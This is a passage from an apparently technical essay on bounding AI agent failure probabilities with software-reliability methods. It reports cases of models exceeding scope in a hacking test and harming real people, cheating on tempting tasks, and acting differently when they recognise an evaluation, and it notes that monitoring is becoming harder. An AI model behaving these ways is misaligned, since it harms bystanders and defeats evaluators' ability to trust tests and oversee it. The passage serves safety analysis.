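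A different way to combine the two is to build the system around them. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes a method in which the structure of the system leads to a formula that any engineer can calculate. Take a complex main channel and a simple backup that can make the system safe on its own. The system fails only if both do, and the backup can fail only if its design has a flaw, so

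failure probability ≤ P(main channel fails) · P(backup has a flaw).

Multiplying the two probabilities is legitimate here, although it wasn't for two versions of the same program. Whether the backup has a flaw depends on its design, not on how difficult the input is. If the main channel fails once in 10,000 demands and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the backup is flawed, the product is 10⁻⁷, and ordinary evidence can support both factors. An assessor still has to consider whether doubts about one channel are also doubts about the other, as they probably are if the same people wrote both specifications and overlooked the same danger.

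For an AI agent, the backup could be a short program that blocks irreversible actions. With such a design, the complex part doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini mention British guidelines for nuclear plants under which safety analysts may never assume a software failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues against abandoning quantification altogether. He shows that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, but accepts that this won't be practical in every case.

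### Robust models and comparisons

Another reply to the sceptics is to widen the model until it plausibly contains the real system. The analyst can let the ladder's probability of moving up take any value from 0.08 to 0.2 at each step, instead of fixing it at 0.1. The maximum failure probability is then 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the same as for the repair crew that always hurries. This bound covers the previous section's history-dependent ladder, but it is far above the original ladder's failure probability.

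The range can't cover a transition that the model doesn't have, such as the hidden fault that goes straight to level 8. An analyst can add one by allowing a jump to failure with probability up to ε at every step. An ordinary ladder run lasts 1.25 steps on average, so this adds at most 1.25 · ε to the failure probability. To claim a total below 10⁻⁹, the analyst therefore needs a reason from outside the model to believe that unknown jumps have a probability below about one in a billion per step.

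A more modest claim is that one policy is safer than another. Many errors in a model affect both policies in the same way. In the model, a repair crew that hurries fails 246 times as often as one that works normally. If the real probability of moving up is 10% higher than assumed for both crews, each crew's failure probability roughly doubles, but the ratio only rises to 264.

That is enough to choose between the crews, but not to decide whether to run the machine. If a fault missing from the model makes one run in 1,000 fail under either crew, hurrying raises the real failure probability by only 5%. If the missing fault is more common under the normal crew, the ranking could be wrong.

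Comparisons also require a lot of data when they have to come from the real world. *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the journal version of the RAND report, considers this kind of test, in which cars drive in real traffic and statisticians compare them with human drivers. If a car causes 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers do, it must drive about 5.4 billion miles before the difference is significant at the 5% level, by the usual normal approximation. The fleet of 100 cars would need almost 250 years to drive that far.

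### What is particular to AI policies

Unlike aircraft software, which receives readings from known instruments and rarely changes, a policy built on a language model receives whatever people write, in situations its developers may not have imagined. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

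A small mismatch between testing and deployment can invalidate a very small bound. If one request in a million is of a kind absent from the tests, and the policy fails on 1% of those, they add 10⁻⁸ to its failure probability. That is ten times a bound of 10⁻⁹, and the tests could not have detected it. A policy may be better after retraining, as software may be after a bug fix, but the old version's failure-free tests no longer count as evidence unless someone can show that the change was harmless.

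It is also hard to list the unsafe states in advance. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. An analysis that defined failure as an event inside the simulated network would have counted all nine runs as safe, and a bound based on that definition could be proved correctly and still exclude these failures.

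The incident also raises a problem that aircraft software doesn't have. An AI policy may behave differently when it takes a situation to be a test, and if it does, test runs and real runs are not samples from the same distribution. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test.

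*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes an audit by Anthropic in which 43% of transcripts showed Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice. If, as a worst case, a policy recognises 90% of tests, never fails in those, and never mistakes real use for a test, it is ten times as likely to fail in real use as in testing. Three million test runs without a failure would then support a bound of 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁶, and if the policy recognised every test, they would support no bound.

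The evidence so far is mixed, however, on whether models behave differently when they notice a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post its author calls very tentative, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it. The rate dropped to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

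*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models tested did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its idea of what the evaluation was for did. The correct objective raised its success rate substantially, and an incorrect one lowered it.

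A failure rate from testing may be too high or too low, and a bound is useful only if the analyst can rule out that it is too low. Anthropic reports how often its models notice tests but, as cheema complains, says little about how much noticing changes their behavior. An analyst would need to know the size of that effect to correct a bound.

Exhaustive model checking is less exposed to this problem. A network whose action depends only on the current state must take the same action in a check as in use, provided it receives exactly the same input. Identical input is easy to provide for the taxi or the blood bank. But a language-model agent receives a long text, and any detail missing from the model of its environment could let it tell a check from real use.

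If testing can't settle the matter, monitoring during use becomes more important. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on tests of models before their release, reports that monitoring is also getting more difficult. The technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

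### From one run to ten million

A probability per run means little without the number of runs. If runs are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At the ladder's 1.86 × 10⁻⁷, that gives the following:

| Runs | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.019 | 1.8% |
| 1 million | 0.19 | 17% |
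| 10 million | 1.86 | 84% |
| 100 million | 18.6 | over 99.99999% |

Very small failure probabilities come up because a popular service could quickly reach ten million runs. A policy that fails once in 5.4 million runs would probably fail at least once in that many. To keep the chance of any failure in ten million runs below 1%, the failure probability per run has to be about 10⁻⁹ or lower.

Correlation between runs changes how failures are spread, but the expected number is still n · p. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes a system by two unknown numbers, the probability that a run fails and the probability that it fails if the previous run did. If the second number is 0.9 and the ladder's overall rate stays the same, failures come in groups of ten on average, and the chance of at least one failure in ten million runs drops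 from 84% to 17%.

If a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe over n runs is at most n · p, where p is the probability that any one run fails, even if failures are correlated. But correlation weakens the test evidence used to bound p. If failures come in groups of ten, three million runs without a failure are only as informative as 300,000 independent runs, and the bound on p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. Correlation also matters if the damage grows with the number of failures, or if one copy of the policy is supposed to catch another's mistakes.

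Copies of an AI policy have the same weights, so a flaw in the safety analysis applies to all of them at once. In the earlier example, the computed probability was 10⁻⁹, the chance of a flaw was one in a thousand, and the failure probability with a flaw was 10⁻⁴. The overall probability per run was about 10⁻⁷. Treating ten million runs as independent at that rate gives a 64% chance of at least one failure. But the analysis is either sound for all the runs or flawed for all of them, so the correct figure is

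0.999 · 1% + 0.001 · 100% ≈ 1.1%.

The expected number of failures is about one in both calculations. The correct calculation gives a 99.9% chance that the analysis is sound and failures are very unlikely, and a 0.1% chance of about 1,000 failures. In the second case, the first failure comes after about 10,000 runs on average. Operators who can detect it and shut down every copy may be able to prevent the rest, but this doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic.
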